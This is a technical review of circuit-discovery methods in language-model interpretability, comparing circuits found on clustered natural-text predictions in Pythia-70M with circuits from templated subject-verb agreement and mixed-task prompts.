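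Susceptibilities could give a circuit search a starting point. Each entry in the vector belongs to one component, so a cluster's average vector is a rough list of the components that matter more or less than usual. It doesn't show how the components are connected or at which token positions they act. As with POLCA, the clusters would also need a loss cutoff before the search.

The same group has also explored a different use of susceptibilities. *Patterning* (2026) treats them as a link between changes in the data and changes in a model's internal structure. Gordon and colleagues point out that one can invert this link to look for changes to the training data that would produce a desired structure.

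## The circuits behind two discovered clusters

Marks and colleagues ran an automated circuit search on their clusters from Pythia-70M. The search produced thousands of circuits, and they published annotated versions for two clusters. In cluster 382, the model continues sequences such as numbered lists, and in cluster 475 it predicts the word "to". Each circuit seemed to contain more than one mechanism, although each cluster had looked like the product of only one.

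### From a cluster to a circuit

The nodes of these circuits are SAE features, together with the errors that the autoencoders leave over. As in their indirect-effect vectors, Marks and colleagues use the loss on the answer token as the metric:

m(x) = −log P(answer | x)

They again estimate how much m would change if they set a feature to zero. To score the feature for the whole cluster, they sum these effects over all the positions t in a sample x and average over the N samples:

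scoreᵢ = (1/N) Σₓ Σₜ effectᵢₜ(x)

A feature is kept if the absolute value of its score exceeds a node threshold, so a circuit can also contain features that make the prediction worse. Each feature appears in the circuit only once. In a circuit for a templated task, by contrast, the same feature at two positions would count as two nodes, so a reader could see where in the sentence it matters.

For the circuits, Marks and colleagues use the more accurate estimate, which averages the gradient at ten points. In the earlier example of a nearly certain prediction, this estimate gives 0.36 nats, compared with a true effect of 0.31 and a simple estimate of 0.027.

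Edges get scores too. Suppose an earlier feature u influences a later feature d. The edge's score is an estimate of how much the loss would change if u stopped acting on d directly, while everything between them kept its normal value:

edge(u → d) ≈ (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (0 − u)

Here ∂d/∂u covers only the direct path from u to d. If u is 2, each unit of u adds 0.5 to d, and each unit of d lowers the loss by 0.1 nats, then the score is (−0.1) × 0.5 × (−2) = 0.1. Edges whose absolute score exceeds an edge threshold stay in the circuit.

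For cluster 382, the node threshold was 0.4 and the edge threshold was 0.04. An effect of 0.4 nats would cut the answer's probability by about a third. Few single features matter that much, and the circuit leaves out everything with a modest effect. The scale is a little uncertain, though, because the formula in Marks and colleagues' 2024 preprint sums the ten gradients instead of averaging them, which would make every effect ten times as large.

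### Cluster 382: incrementing sequences

One sample in this cluster is a set of installation instructions. "Step 1", "Step 2" and "Step 3" each introduce a sentence or two, and the model has to predict "4" after the next "Step". Another is a line of code that lists the numbers from 1 to 7 and continues with "8". The model has to find the latest number and add one.

Marks and colleagues describe roughly these stages in the circuit:

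1. Early features detect particular number tokens, such as "3".
2. Later features represent the number more generally and also cover forms such as "iii" and "Three".
3. Succession features in the layer 3 attention output promote the next item after many different numbers and letters.
4. Narrow induction features each handle one number in a repeated setting. One of them recognizes text of the form "A3 … A", where A can be any string, and carries information forward from the "3".
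5. Features in layer 5, the last layer, combine these results. The most strongly active one promotes "4" after "3" in lists that repeat the same string before each number, such as "Chapter 1 … Chapter 2 … Chapter 3 … Chapter".

In the installation instructions, the current token is "Step", so the model can't just increment it. Induction can find the previous "Step" and retrieve the "3" that came after it, and succession can then turn the "3" into "4". Marks and colleagues describe induction and succession features working together in this way on their project page.

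This division of labor is not exact. The induction feature for "A3 … A" promotes "4" as well as "3" and "III", and a similar feature for 7 promotes "7", "vii" and "8". These features may contain some information about the next number, or later features may do the incrementing, with "4" appearing as a downstream effect.

Marks and colleagues filtered out induction samples, but their filter detects only repeated pairs of tokens. It therefore keeps predictions in which copying is just one step, such as copying the "3" before predicting "4".

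The feature for "3" and "4" is also a clue to what the cluster contains. Scores are averaged over all the samples, and a feature that handles only one number can matter only where that number occurs. If "4" were the answer in one sample in ten, the feature would need an average effect of 4 nats in those samples to reach the threshold of 0.4. So either "4" is a common answer in the cluster or the model depends very heavily on this feature when it predicts "4". Marks and colleagues don't report how often each number is the answer. Similar features for rarer numbers might well exist but fall below the threshold.

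### The same behavior from curated tokens

Researchers already knew of a component that increments numbers. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) started from a curated list of tokens in eight kinds of sequence, including numerals up to 200, number words, days, months and letters. They looked for attention heads that map a token to its successor.

Their test requires no sentences. It takes one token t and calculates what a head would contribute to the output if it attended only to that token:

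logits = W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E t)

W_E is the embedding matrix, MLP₀ the first MLP block, W_OV the matrix that turns what the head attends to into its output, and W_U the unembedding matrix. A head passes the test for "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than any other day. Gould and colleagues call it a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

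This shows what the head does with a number once it attends to it, but not how it finds the right number in a document. The induction features in cluster 382 suggest how it might do so for "Step 3 … Step". Marks and colleagues could see this part of the process because their samples included whole contexts.

Gould and colleagues found more detail than the cluster circuit shows by studying one head in Pythia-1.4B. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the vectors the head receives for number tokens, and numbers with the same last digit tended to share their most important feature. Other sequences had the same kind of feature, so the feature for 2 applies to "32", "172", "February" and "second". A linear classifier trained only on numerals gave the correct last digit for 94 of 102 tokens from the other sequences, where the "digit" of a month or a letter comes from its place in the order. Marks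 and colleagues' features for "3", "iii" and "Three" also suggest a shared representation of number, but a pattern in last digits would be hard to notice in lists that rarely go past nine.

Gould and colleagues then tested the head on ordinary text, using 128 passages of 512 tokens from the Pile. They replaced the head's direct contribution to each prediction with its average. Succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's total reduction in loss. Another 33.1% came from three other behaviors: completing acronyms, copying earlier tokens, and predicting an item further along a sequence than the next one. The remaining 28.7% fit none of their categories.

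In one succession case, a scientific text contains the citation marker "[@B2]" and later reaches "[@B", where the answer is "3". This has the same form as "A3 … A". The same head also helps predict "GS" after "Generalized Single Step Single Solve (" in an acronym case. Clustering would probably put these two predictions in different groups and produce a separate circuit for each, so the shared head would go unnoticed unless someone compared the circuits. Gould and colleagues could see it because they fixed the head and varied the text.

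The agreement between the two projects is encouraging because Marks and colleagues didn't choose numbered lists in advance. But the evidence isn't fully independent, since they knew about successor heads when they labeled the features. They also don't report whether the succession features in layer 3 come from a head that would pass the successor test. Checking this would be easy and would show whether clustering had found the same component or only a similar behavior.

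### Cluster 475: predicting "to"

The samples in this cluster include "whether the defendant should be allowed to", "Reader bloggers are asked to" and "he would like Britain to". The behavior seems to be predicting the "to" that begins an infinitive.

According to Marks and colleagues, the model first detects verbs that often take an infinitive, such as "remember" and "require". The circuit then has two routes. One detects words that an infinitive can follow directly, including present-tense verbs, participles and adjectives, such as "excited" in "They were excited to". The other detects objects that can come between a verb and its infinitive, such as "us" in "They asked us to". Both routes promote "to" in layer 5, but they don't fully overlap before that layer.

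It makes sense that the model would treat these constructions differently. "Excited" is good evidence for "to" by itself, but "us" isn't, because "They asked us" often continues with "to" and "They saw us" rarely does. To predict "to" after an object, the model needs information about the earlier verb, which may be why the circuit starts with features for particular verbs.

Marks and colleagues used a node threshold of 0.25 for this circuit and an edge threshold of 0.001, which is 40 times lower than the other circuit's edge threshold. The low edge threshold makes it more convincing that the routes are separate, since even a weak direct connection between two of the circuit's features should appear. The routes could still meet through features that fall below the node threshold.

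The labels deserve some caution because the texts that illustrate these features include "According to" and "This infection leads to", where "to" is a preposition. At least one of the features therefore seems to respond to words that "to" tends to follow, whether "to" is a preposition or begins an infinitive. If every answer in the cluster is "to", sorting samples by answer token would also have found them all, mixed with other uses of the word. Clustering improved on that only if it put most of the prepositions in other clusters, and Marks and colleagues don't say whether it did.

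### One prediction or many

Marks and colleagues describe each of the two clusters as a union of distinct mechanisms. The clustering may have been too coarse and combined samples the model handles differently, in which case finer clusters would have simpler circuits. Or the model may use several mechanisms together on a single prediction. Splitting the cluster wouldn't help then, because even one sample would have a complicated circuit.

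The node scores can't distinguish these cases because they are averages. Suppose a cluster has ten samples, and call the two mechanisms P and Q. If P has an effect of 1 nat in five samples and Q has an effect of 1 nat in the other five, each averages 0.5 nats. The averages are the same if both have an effect of 0.5 nats in all ten.

Edges contain a bit more information, because an edge gets a score only from samples where the earlier feature is active and influences a later feature that matters for the answer. Connected features therefore work together in at least some samples.

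On this evidence, cluster 382 does seem to combine two mechanisms. Marks and colleagues found that its induction and succession features feed into the same features in layer 5, and the installation instructions seem to require both. But "union" is then slightly misleading, because retrieving "3" and incrementing it are consecutive steps of one calculation. The cluster is also a union in another sense, because it uses separate narrow features for different numbers. It's debatable whether those count as separate mechanisms. In their copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits that differed in structure but did much the same thing.

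Cluster 475 looks more like one that was too coarse. The last word of a context is usually either a word like "excited" or an object like "us", so each sample should mainly need one route. The published samples fit this, since "allowed" and "asked" are participles and "Britain" is an object. The weak connection between the routes also fits, although routes that contributed independently to the same prediction would be weakly connected too.

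One could test this by ablating P, Q or both in individual samples and measuring how far the gap between the answer's logit and its strongest competitor's logit falls. The gap is a better measure than the loss here, because the loss barely changes while the model remains confident. The invented numbers below show the patterns to look for in a single sample.

| Fall after removing P | Fall after removing Q | Fall after removing both | Interpretation |
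|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | The sample uses only P |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | P and Q each add support for the answer |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | P and Q are steps in one calculation |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | P and Q can each replace the other |

If some samples have the pattern in the first row and others have its mirror image, the cluster is too coarse. The researcher could split it by pattern and check that each part has a smaller circuit that works equally well. Any of the other three patterns would mean that the model combines mechanisms within one prediction. The last pattern is a particular problem for Marks and colleagues' method, which scores features one at a time. If removing either mechanism alone changes nothing, neither gets a high score, and the circuit may leave out both.

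To make the test fair, the researcher should choose the features for P and Q using one half of the cluster and run the ablations on the other half. Ablating an equal number of other features from the circuit would show how much damage to expect from removing that many features, regardless of which ones they are.

### Grouping the features in a circuit (2026)

Some circuits contain hundreds of features, so reading them one by one takes a lot of work. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) automates part of this by combining similar features into "supernodes".

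Features from different layers are hard to compare because their directions belong to different spaces. Cao and colleagues instead describe each feature by the 500 token positions where it is most active, giving more weight to positions where it is stronger. They represent each position by the model's activations from all layers, so every feature is described in the same space. They measure the distance between two features with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the weight on one set of positions must move, at minimum, to match the weight on the other. Features that are active in similar contexts are therefore close even if they come from different layers. A clustering algorithm then merges the closest features into supernodes.

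Cao and colleagues applied this to incrementing sequences, using new samples rather than cluster 382. They took confident predictions from the Pile and sorted about 18,000 of them into 500 groups by running k-means on the model's activations. The model was apparently Gemma-2-2B, because they mention a feature in layer 18 and their other model has only 12 layers. Gemma-2-2B is roughly 30 times the size of Pythia-70M. For each sample in a group of interest, they found a separate circuit with 200 features and compressed it to ten supernodes.

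They then looked for features that ended up together again and again. For two features u and v, the similarity is

n_uv / (n_u + n_v − n_uv)

where n_u and n_v are the numbers of circuits that contain each feature, and n_uv is the number in which they share a supernode. If u appears in 40 circuits and v in 30, and they share a supernode in 20, the similarity is 20/50, or 0.4. Spectral clustering on these similarities gives what Cao and colleagues call modular feature groups.

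Cao and colleagues show two such groups for incrementing sequences. One detects opening parentheses, presumably because many of the samples are lists with items such as "(1)" and "(2)". The other consists of induction features, so induction seems to contribute to incrementing in a much larger model as well. Neither group is for succession, but they selected the groups they found interesting, so this doesn't mean succession features are missing.

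Cao and colleagues interpret these groups as features with the same functional role. The distance supports this only indirectly, because it compares where features are active, not what they do to the output. Two features could be active on the same text while one promotes the answer and the other suppresses it. Cao and colleagues also describe an induction feature that is active on "03" in a text that earlier contained "02". If they mean this literally, the feature detects that the sequence has continued after the model has read "03", so that activation can't have helped to predict "03".

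The supernodes are also only moderately coherent. To test them, Cao and colleagues had a language model write a caption for a supernode based on three of its features. The model then picked out three other members from a mix that included three outsiders, so guessing would be right half the time. With 200 features in 20 supernodes, accuracy was 64% for circuits in Gemma-2-2B and 74% for circuits in GPT-2 small. The best alternative method they tried at this size reached 62% and 72%. The modular groups rely on larger supernodes, with 200 features in only ten, and Cao and colleagues didn't test those in the same way.

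Finding a separate circuit for each sample, rather than averaging across a cluster, would let researchers count how often features from two groups appear in the same circuit. These counts would be direct evidence about whether the model combines mechanisms in one prediction, but Cao and colleagues don't report them.

### Circuits without scores

Marks and colleagues give no faithfulness scores for any of the cluster circuits, either in the preprint or in the conference version a year later. In the conference version, they acknowledge that much of their evaluation is qualitative. For clusters 382 and 475, we therefore know which features have large estimated effects, but not whether those features are enough to produce the predictions. This gap is serious because the high node thresholds exclude features with small effects, and many such features could together account for a lot of the behavior.

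The usual faithfulness formula would work with the loss as the metric. Suppose the full model has an average loss of 0.1 nats on new samples from the cluster, the fully ablated model 6.1, and the circuit alone 1.6. The faithfulness would be (1.6 − 6.1) / (0.1 − 6.1) = 0.75. The main difficulty is finding suitable new samples. Some clusters are small, and splitting a cluster of 20 samples in half leaves ten to find the circuit and ten to test it. Features for particular tokens may also be useless on the test samples. For example, if all the samples with "4" as their answer were in the first half, the feature that increments "3" would not help predict any answers in the second.

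Marks and colleagues also don't say how they chose the two clusters they annotated. If they looked for circuits that were easy to interpret, the circuits for the thousands of other clusters are probably harder to interpret.

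## The same circuit method on templated agreement sentences

Marks and colleagues also applied their circuit method to templated sentences testing subject–verb agreement in the same model, Pythia-70M. Here they did measure faithfulness. The results are the natural comparison for the circuits behind clusters 382 and 475, although the two cases differ in more than the text.

### The agreement task

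They used four sentence structures and found a separate circuit for each.

| Structure | Example prompt | Verb the model should prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | "are" over "is" |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | "like" over "likes" |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | "does" over "do" |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | "have" over "has" |

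In the last two structures, another noun comes between the subject and its verb. After "The athlete that the managers like", the verb has to agree with "athlete", although "managers" is closer.

Each prompt has a counterfactual that differs only in the number of the subject. "The secretaries near the cars" becomes "The secretary near the cars", which makes "has" the correct verb. The metric compares the two verbs:

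m(x) = log P(wrong verb | x) − log P(right verb | x)

"Right" and "wrong" are relative to the original prompt, so a feature gets a positive score if swapping in its counterfactual value pushes the model toward the wrong verb. The metric equals the difference between the two verbs' logits, because the rest of the vocabulary affects both log-probabilities equally.

This means the model doesn't have to predict a verb at all. "The parents" could continue with "of", "who" or a comma, and the metric ignores all of them. The condition for cluster samples is much stricter. Even the looser loss cutoff requires the model to give the answer token a probability above about 74%, which "are" would rarely get after "The parents". Clustering is therefore unlikely to find this kind of agreement in ordinary text, however well the model handles it.

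### Small circuits, with some help

Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance on held-out sentences, while Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. The comparison slightly favors features, because a feature circuit can also contain SAE errors, and each error node is a whole vector, while a neuron is a single number. Removing the residual stream error nodes severely damaged the circuits, and did more harm than removing those for the attention and MLP outputs.

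The opposite test, called completeness, ablates the circuit, leaves everything else running, and measures how much of the performance survives. Ablating only a few feature nodes eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb, even with all the SAE errors left in place, while the same result took hundreds of neurons.

Two choices make a high faithfulness score easier to reach. Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onward, because early features often respond to particular words and the test sentences contain different ones. They also replaced each node outside the circuit with its average value at each position across the agreement sentences. These averages keep what the sentences share, so the circuit only has to supply whether the subject is singular or plural.

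This second choice would make the faithfulness score unusable on some clusters. If every answer in cluster 475 is "to", a model with every node set to its average over that cluster may well still predict "to". The fully ablated model would then score almost as well as the full one, so the denominator of the faithfulness formula would be close to zero. Getting a usable score would require zero ablation or averages over more general text.

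### The circuit across a relative clause

To keep the number of features manageable, Marks and colleagues annotated a smaller circuit for agreement across a relative clause. With a node threshold of 0.1, it had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21.

Fewer than 100 nodes explain most of the performance in general, but the 86 nodes in the circuit that people can read explain only a fifth. The general result may be an average over the four structures, and agreement across a relative clause may need more nodes. The 86 also include features in the earliest layers, which can't contribute to a score measured from layer 2 onward.

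The annotated circuit has two pathways. In one, features in the embeddings and MLP blocks detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and later features promote the matching verb forms. The other starts with the same detectors. Features that mark the boundaries of clauses and phrases then carry the subject's number to the end of the relative clause, where the model makes its prediction.

The circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase shares over 85% of its features with this one, and many of the shared features detect both kinds of phrase. The model therefore seems to treat "that the managers like" and "near the cars" as similar interruptions. Marks and colleagues found less overlap with the circuits for the other two structures. This makes sense because those structures have no phrase to cross, but the annotated versions also used thresholds twice as high, which leaves out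 weaker features that the circuits might share.

### Neurons can be sparse too

The contrast between 100 features and 1,500 neurons now seems to result partly from how neurons are defined. An MLP block expands its input into a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a matrix to return to the size of the residual stream. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that the earlier comparison used the entries of the final output, and they instead use the activations before the last multiplication. The nonlinearity acts on each of those entries separately, which encourages the model to give single entries distinct roles, while nothing similar applies to the output entries.

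Arora and colleagues ran the same four agreement tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, which has over 100 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. At similar faithfulness, circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. The MLP activation circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits with the ten-gradient estimate from the earlier work.

Another estimate, RelP, closed the remaining gap. It freezes the nonlinear parts of the model, such as the attention weights, at their values on the current prompt, then takes a single gradient through the rest. The MLP blocks need a correction because they multiply two functions of the same input. For the product x · x, the input times the gradient is x · 2x, which is twice the output, so RelP halves the gradient through these products. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

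Arora and colleagues found the same pattern in two Gemma 2 models but didn't test Pythia-70M, so the figure of 1,500 neurons may not shrink as much there. Their result means that a small circuit isn't evidence for SAE features as such. It also suggests that circuit size depends heavily on the choice of nodes and scoring method, even when the sentences stay the same.

### What a counterfactual removes

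An agreement circuit and a cluster circuit differ in several settings.

| Setting | Agreement | Clusters 382 and 475 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement value | From the counterfactual prompt | Zero |
| Metric | Difference between two verbs | Log-probability of one answer |
| Token positions | Scored separately | Summed |
| Node threshold | 0.1 or 0.2 | 0.4 and 0.25 |
| Edge threshold | 0.01 or 0.02 | 0.04 and 0.001 |

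The first two settings are easy to confuse, because both of them remove parts of the model's computation from the circuit. An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose three components determine the logits of "have" and "has" after "The secretaries near the cars":

- Subject number is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. It adds its value to "have" and subtracts it from "has".
- Verb expected is 1 in both prompts and adds 3 to both verbs.
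- Preference for "have" is 1 in both prompts and adds 0.5 to "have".

If the rest of the vocabulary counts as one token with a logit of 0, "have" has a logit of 4.5 and "has" a logit of 2, so the model gives "have" a probability of 91%. The table shows how much replacing each component worsens the prediction.

| Component | Counterfactual value, two verbs | Zero, two verbs | Zero, loss on "have" |
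|---|---|---|---|
| Subject number | 4 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Verb expected | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Preference for "have" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

With counterfactual values, only the subject's number gets a score. The other two components are the same in both prompts, so swapping their values changes nothing. Zero ablation also gives a score to the preference for "have", but not to the expectation of a verb, which helps both verbs equally and cancels in the metric. With the settings used for clusters, shown in the last column, all three components get a score. A cluster circuit would therefore tend to be larger even if the model did the same thing on both kinds of text.

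Whether the smaller circuit is better depends on what one wants to explain. The counterfactual isolates how the model chooses between "have" and "has". The cluster settings also include how it comes to expect a verb, which a full account of the prediction needs. A counterfactual can also miss features that affect the choice itself. In "The athlete that the managers like", a feature that detects the plural "managers" may push the model toward the wrong verb, but it gets no score because it is equally active when the subject is "athletes". By the same reasoning, the boundary features in the annotated circuit must respond at least slightly to the subject's number, or they would not have been included.

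This cancellation has occurred in work on indirect object identification. Ferrando and Voita found several heads in GPT-2 small that contributed to nearly every prediction but were missing from the published circuit. When they subtracted the contributions on the three-name prompts, these generic heads disappeared from their results too. Previous-token heads, for example, mattered about equally for both kinds of prompt.

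Arora and colleagues came close to testing this setting in isolation. They searched for agreement circuits again using only the original sentences, with zero in place of the counterfactual values, and kept the evaluation the same. MLP activations still gave much smaller circuits than the other node types they compared, and RelP still did better than the older estimate. So the method can find sparse circuits without a counterfactual. But the metric was still the difference between two verbs and the positions were still aligned, so the test only partly matched the cluster settings.

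They also tested attribution patching on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public set of tests for circuit methods. The score is the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 over all circuit sizes, so lower is better. On five tasks in Llama 3.1, attribution patching scored 0.08 with counterfactual values and 0.15 with averages, while random circuits scored 0.74. The advantage of counterfactual values may be smaller than these scores suggest, because the benchmark tests every circuit by replacing what lies outside it with counterfactual values. That favors methods that used the same values to find the circuit.

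A poor counterfactual can also produce a clean circuit for the wrong behavior. *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for the circuit behind a single question, reports that one way of corrupting multiple-choice questions gives circuits for how the model relates the question to the choices, while another gives circuits that mostly match the option labels.

### Thresholds and token positions

The cluster thresholds measure a change in loss, while the agreement threshold measures a change in the gap between two logits. Suppose the model gives the answer a probability of 95% and has one serious competitor. To raise the loss by 0.4 nats, the threshold for cluster 382, a feature would have to account for about 2.4 of the gap between the two logits. For cluster 475, it would have to account for about 1.9. In the annotated agreement circuit, a feature needed to change the gap by only 0.1. The cluster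 circuits therefore leave out many features that an agreement circuit would have included. Zero ablation has the opposite effect, letting more features in, and there is no simple way to tell which effect is larger.

Node counts aren't comparable either, because only the agreement circuits count a feature separately at each position. The agreement prompts are only a few words long, but a cluster circuit with 50 features in a 100-token context could involve up to 5,000 combinations of feature and position.

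Aligned positions are hard to do without. Even with templates, Rai and colleagues build counterfactual prompts with the same number of tokens as the originals, so that each activation has a counterpart to swap in. Haklay and colleagues developed a two-part method to keep positions while letting the prompts vary in length.

The first part scores each connection separately at each position. Connections through attention are harder to score because they link different positions. For each attention head, the method estimates the effect of replacing only the information the head receives from one earlier token, or only the information that determines where it attends. On the task about the years of a war in GPT-2 small, this reached similar faithfulness with orders of magnitude fewer edges than circuits without positions. Some of that reduction follows from the definition, because a circuit without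 positions must include each of its edges at every position.

The second part aligns spans by role, using a schema (a set of labels) that a language model writes and applies. If the subject is "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another, the method treats each as a single position and sums its tokens' scores.

How a prompt is divided into spans affects how faithful the resulting circuit is. When Haklay and colleagues gave a language model only the text to divide, it put all four digits of the starting year in one span. When they also marked the tokens that most affected the prediction, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as a human-designed schema did. The circuits from the second schema were more faithful at small sizes, and about as faithful as those from the human one. Grammar alone may therefore be a poor guide for aligning natural text, since the spans that affect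 the analyzed model's prediction may not be the obvious ones.

Schemas probably wouldn't work on clusters without changes, because they require the same spans in the same order in every example. Haklay and colleagues tested only templated sentences about names, years and professions. In cluster 475, "he would like Britain to" has an object before "to", while "Reader bloggers are asked to" doesn't. A researcher could write a schema for each construction, but would first have to notice that the cluster contains both. The lists in cluster 382 also have different numbers of items, so an earlier "Step" in one sample may have no counterpart in another.

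### Tracing a prediction without a template

Information flow routes, which Ferrando and Voita introduced in 2024, don't require a template or a counterfactual. The method starts at the vector from which the model makes its prediction and works backward. Each vector in the model is a sum of contributions from earlier components. It keeps the contributions closest to the sum, moves to the vectors they came from, and repeats.

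For a sum y and one contribution z, closeness is

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

where ‖ ‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. If y = (3, 1) is the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 1), the proximities are 3 and 1. Dividing by their total gives the contributions importances of 0.75 and 0.25. The method keeps everything above a threshold, typically a few percent.

The method needs only one run of the model per prediction. Ferrando and Voita report that it took 5 seconds for 50 examples of indirect object identification, compared with 8 minutes for Conmy and colleagues' automated search. This speed made the method practical for ordinary text, and they applied it to Llama 2-7B on 1,000 sentences from C4, a large collection of web pages.

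Each token was represented by a vector of the importance of every attention head and MLP block. When these vectors were plotted, function words such as prepositions formed distinct groups, and so did the later pieces of split words. The groups depended more on the current token than on the next one, whereas the gradient methods tend to group examples that share an answer.

One small group showed a behavior that nobody would have thought to write a template for. In 823 of its 826 cases, the token was the first period in a text. Most of the middle layers added practically nothing at that token. When processing later tokens, the model handled the period much like the marker that begins a text, until near the final layers. This happened even when the period belonged to "St." in a name.

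The weakness is that a large contribution to a vector needn't affect the answer. In our toy example, the component that adds 3 to both verbs would look more important than the one that chooses between them. On the benchmark, Arora and colleagues list an average score of 0.59 for information flow routes, much worse than the 0.08 for RelP. On indirect object identification, the routes scored 0.83, worse than a random circuit's 0.74. The benchmark rewards finding the circuit for a contrast, which the routes aren't designed to do. Even so, they are probably more useful for deciding what to study than as finished circuits.

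### Comparisons with natural text

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) provides the most direct test of a templated circuit on natural text. It used synthetic prompts to identify four induction heads in OLMoE, an open language model, and then removed them while the model processed OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. At the positions where induction should help, removing these heads affected the model's top prediction 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers, and affected the correct token's logit 13.5 times as much. Removing the induction heads found in the same way in a Pythia model also hurt its predictions on natural text.

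These heads do something similar on both kinds of text. But the test can't reveal heads that matter only on natural text, because the search for heads never used any. This matters because over half of what Gould and colleagues' successor head contributed on passages from the Pile wasn't succession. A fair comparison of the circuits would require searching for the same behavior separately in templated and natural text, with the same model, metric and number of nodes, and then testing each circuit on the other's data.

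*CircuitSteer* (2026) did run separate searches in Gemma-2-2B, but it changed only the contrasting prompts and kept the target prompts fixed. When OpenWebText replaced the original contrasts on a toxicity task, only 7% of the edges that appeared in either circuit appeared in both. Yet the vectors computed from the circuits to steer the model stayed fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.60, and still worked.

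On a second task, sycophancy in multiple-choice questions, the method failed completely with natural text. Without contrasts in the same multiple-choice format, it couldn't separate features for sycophancy from features for the format. This is the clearest example of the advantage of matched contrasts. In the toxicity result, a very different set of edges led to much the same behavior, which is a reason not to read too much into the edges of any one circuit.

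### What "cleaner" could mean

A clean circuit might be one with few nodes. Node counts exist for the agreement circuits, but they can't be compared with those for the cluster circuits because the thresholds and counting rules differ. Applying the cluster settings to the agreement sentences would fix this. If the agreement circuits grew a lot under those settings, much of any difference in size would come from the settings rather than the text.

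"Clean" could also mean faithful. Only the agreement circuits have faithfulness scores, and the annotated one's score is low, at 0.21. A cluster circuit with the same score would be as clean in this sense as the templated example, but it would explain the cluster poorly.

The best evidence that the agreement circuit is easy to describe comes from Marks and colleagues, who asked people with a background in machine learning to rate how interpretable individual features were, from 0 to 100. The 30 most important features for agreement across a relative clause averaged 62.3, compared with 52.8 for random features and about 30 for neurons in the same task. Neither of the two clusters has such ratings.

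However, the ratings also include a circuit from text without a template. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell biographies of male professors from those of female nurses. They found its circuit with zero ablation and summed positions, as they did for clusters. The top 30 features averaged 81.5, well above those for agreement. Part of the gap probably comes from the subject matter, because a feature for words about nursing is easier to describe than one for plural nouns, and the raters often overlooked grammar. But the result shows that natural text and zero ablation can still produce features that people can interpret.

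The features were also useful for reducing a classifier's reliance on gender. Of the 67 features in the circuit, the researchers judged 55 irrelevant to profession, mostly because they responded to gender, and removed them. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while its accuracy on gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. The classification task had a known label, which a cluster lacks, so this result only partly substitutes for testing the clusters.

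Even a small circuit can be hard to describe. Arora and colleagues looked at 500 neurons in a circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase. One of the most important had strong negative activations on plural subjects in English and positive activations on what seemed to be Spanish and Portuguese verb forms meaning "can". They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

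The templated circuits look no cleaner than the clusters on the remaining meaning, a single mechanism. The annotated agreement circuit has two pathways even though all its prompts follow one pattern, so the two routes in cluster 475 aren't by themselves a sign that clustering mixed unrelated samples. It also isn't settled how many mechanisms agreement involves. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found two nearly separate groups of circuits in GPT-2 small, in contrast to the 85% overlap in Pythia-70M. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their test of word frequency on agreement and again found circuits that differed in structure but mostly worked across frequency bands. Counting shared features or edges therefore can't settle whether a circuit is one mechanism or several, on either kind of text.

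## Testing whether clusters separate mechanisms, on mixed task datasets (2026)

If counting shared edges can't show whether two groups of prompts use the same mechanism, a better test is to find a circuit on one group and run it on the other. Rai and colleagues did this with templated prompts rather than web text. They knew which task each prompt came from, so they could check the clusters from their method, Data-driven Circuit Discovery, against task labels. The clusters from the Pile and Wikipedia had no such labels.

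### The tasks and the circuits

The prompts came from four tasks:

- Indirect object identification, the task about Mary and John.
- Entity binding, where the model has to remember what is in which container. After "The cup is in box A, the pen is in box B. Box B contains the", the answer is "pen".
- Addition, such as "10 + 50 =".
- Sequence completion, where a list of names repeats and the model supplies the next one. This is a form of induction.

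Rai and colleagues used GPT-2 small and two much larger models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each model, they left out tasks it often got wrong, so they used addition only with Llama, and only indirect objects and sequences with GPT-2.

For entity binding, the counterfactual prompt asks about a box that isn't in the list. The main method for scoring edges is EAP-IG, a version of attribution patching that averages several gradients. A circuit consists of the 5% of edges with the highest average scores, which in Llama is still about 50,000 edges.

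### One circuit for two tasks

In the first experiment, Rai and colleagues mixed two tasks in equal parts and found one circuit for all 600 prompts. They then tested it on 200 new prompts from each task. These are the faithfulness scores for addition and entity binding in Llama:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
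| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is nearly useless on the other task. The addition circuit does worse on entity binding than the fully ablated model. The circuit found on the mixed dataset works on both tasks, and on each it does about as well as that task's own circuit.

This happens because the mixed circuit consists mostly of edges from the single-task circuits. It shares 15% of its edges with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit, and 28% with both. The remaining 2% are in neither. Across all the mixtures, models and scoring methods, 88–99% of the edges came from the single-task circuits.

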